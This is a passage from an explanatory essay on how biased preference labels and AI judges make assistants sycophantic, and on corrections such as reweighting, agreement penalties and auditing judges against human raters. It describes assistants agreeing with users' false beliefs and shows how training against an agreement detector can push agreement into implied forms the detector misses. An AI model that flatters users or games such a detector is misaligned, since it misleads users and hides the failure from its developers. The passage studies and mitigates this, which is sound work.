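The estimate moves slightly further from the truth because the formula subtracts ten percentage points that the correct answer never received. A developer who knew that all the stray labels had gone to the other answer would calculate 0.48/0.8 = 0.60, which is the right figure.

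Noise-tolerant losses suit labels from raters who guess. They can also reduce the damage from a mild bias if they shrink the scores, but a developer can reverse the bias only by knowing its direction and which answers it favours.

### A penalty on agreement

Instead of repairing the labels, a developer can subtract points when the assistant agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement:

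$$\rho=\max\left(0,\;\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the original savings example, each agreeing answer scores 0.5 too high, so the penalty is 0.5 and agreement stays at 30%. In the example with absurd answers, the penalty at β = 2 is 0.35, even though agreeing answers score lower on average. The penalty produces the assistant closest to the one ordinary training would have produced, among all those that agree with the false belief no more often than the starting model does.

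The formula sets a separate penalty for each prompt, which would be impractical at scale and might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also describe a single penalty for all false beliefs. It holds agreement steady only on average, so agreement can still rise on some prompts and fall on others. Neither version reduces the sycophancy that the starting model already had.

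The penalty requires a way to recognise false beliefs and a detector for answers that agree with them. People often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can endorse one through selective framing or by leaving out an objection. Suppose the detector misses the one in five agreeing answers that agree only by implication. The starting model agrees openly in 24% of its answers, agrees by implication in 6% and corrects the user in 70%. A penalty of 0.5 cancels the advantage of open agreement but doesn't affect implied agreement. At β = 2, implied agreement grows from 6% to 15% of answers, and total agreement from 30% to 37%. At β = 6, total agreement reaches 67%, most of it undetected.

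The detector would miss all of this growth because it registers only open agreement, which falls from 24% of answers to 11% at β = 6. A developer who relied on the detector would think the assistant had improved. The result therefore needs an independent check, preferably by people.

Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty themselves, but they cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman subtracted an agreement signal from the reward and found less sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. Nobody has yet shown how much of the benefit of preference training this smallest penalty preserves compared with a cruder one.

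| Correction | What the developer needs | What has support so far |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting by whether the user was right | Reliable verdicts on users' claims | An audit of labels, with no model trained on the reweighted data |
| Filtering or a noise-tolerant loss | An estimate of how many labels are random | Methods for random errors, which can leave a shared lean in place or worsen it |
| Penalty on agreement | Detectors for false beliefs and for agreement | A proof, and one best-of-N experiment |

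Developers can also train directly against a measured failure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems propose training methods and data, and the best proposals significantly reduced ten alignment failures. The paper lists sycophancy among the failures that public benchmarks can already measure. These results show that further training can offset a failure, whatever its cause. But they don't show which preference labels were wrong, and training on the same labels again could bring the failure back.

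### Replacing raters with AI judges

Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for feedback based on explicit rules or AI oversight, which would avoid inheriting raters' biases. An AI judge doesn't get tired or skip the fee calculation because a timer is running. But it has its own biases and applies them to every pair, so collecting more of its labels won't average them out.

Written criteria can introduce such a bias by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, from 3,602 found in real conversations with AI systems. Claude Opus then wrote grading criteria for each value. The request did not mention sycophancy, but the criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

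Each value also had a second set of criteria that favoured its opposite. The team trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, under each set for 1,000 steps. For every prompt, the model wrote several answers, a judge scored them against the criteria, and training made answers that scored above the group's average more likely.

| Judge's criteria | Inappropriate agreement after training |
|---|---:|
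| Emphasise the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Emphasise its opposite | 36.93% |

The gap between opposing criteria was 2.95 percentage points, and all 20 values showed a gap. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 5.98 points. The average gap grew steadily during training, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.07 at step 250 and 1.66 at step 500, as the amplification theory predicts.

Emphasising a value added only two points compared with neutral criteria, though, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues had picked the values to make the effect visible. When they chose 20 values at random, the gaps went in both directions. The experiment shows that kind-sounding criteria can teach sycophancy, but it used one small model and hand-picked values, so it can't show how often this happens in commercial training. A developer can guard against the problem by checking the criteria for instructions to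 validate or defer, then testing the judge on conversations where the user is plainly wrong.

AI judges can also lack the judgment a comparison requires. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most models did about as well as guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by roughly ten points either way, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance.

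The comparison somewhat favours people, because the benchmark keeps only pairs on which a researcher was confident and saw a clear difference. Before discussion and filtering, researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues only 53% of the time. Discussing disagreements in pairs and keeping only the confident judgments raised agreement to 68%, measured against researchers who had taken no part in the discussion. Some of the original disagreements came from misreading a proposal, which a conversation can fix quickly. A developer could use the same procedure for other difficult comparisons, but each label would take more expert time.

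The models made systematic errors. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Averaging over both orders cancels a constant preference for one position, but the models most affected by order still tended to be less accurate after averaging. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. In a test on only 18 pairs, removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points.

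Choosing between research proposals is harder than most of the comparisons used to train an assistant, so these results don't rule out AI judges for simpler work. But they show that AI judges are risky where nobody can easily check the answer, which is also where developers most need human judgment.

Models may also favour their own output. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could increase it.

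A judge with this preference could pass over better work by people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while an Epoch designer given the same task produced a clean and simple one.

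The amplification formula suggests that self-preference would matter most when a dataset mixes human and AI answers, or answers from rival models, because the judge's bias can then determine which source scores higher. If a judge scores only answers from a model much like itself, nearly all of them already share the favoured style, so training has little room to increase it.

Before replacing raters with the judge, a developer can have the judge and a group of people label the same pairs, with the order of the answers shuffled and sources available for checking. The pairs should include false claims that the user clearly believes, and human work that experts consider better than the judge's own. Suppose people and the judge both label 500 pairs in which one answer agrees with a false claim. People choose that answer 40% of the time and the judge 48%, and their labels differ on 28% of the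 pairs. The eight-point difference has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Subtracting eight points from the judge's average would correct an estimate of how often agreement wins, but it wouldn't show which of its labels are wrong. For training, the developer would still need people to relabel the kinds of pairs the judge mislabels.
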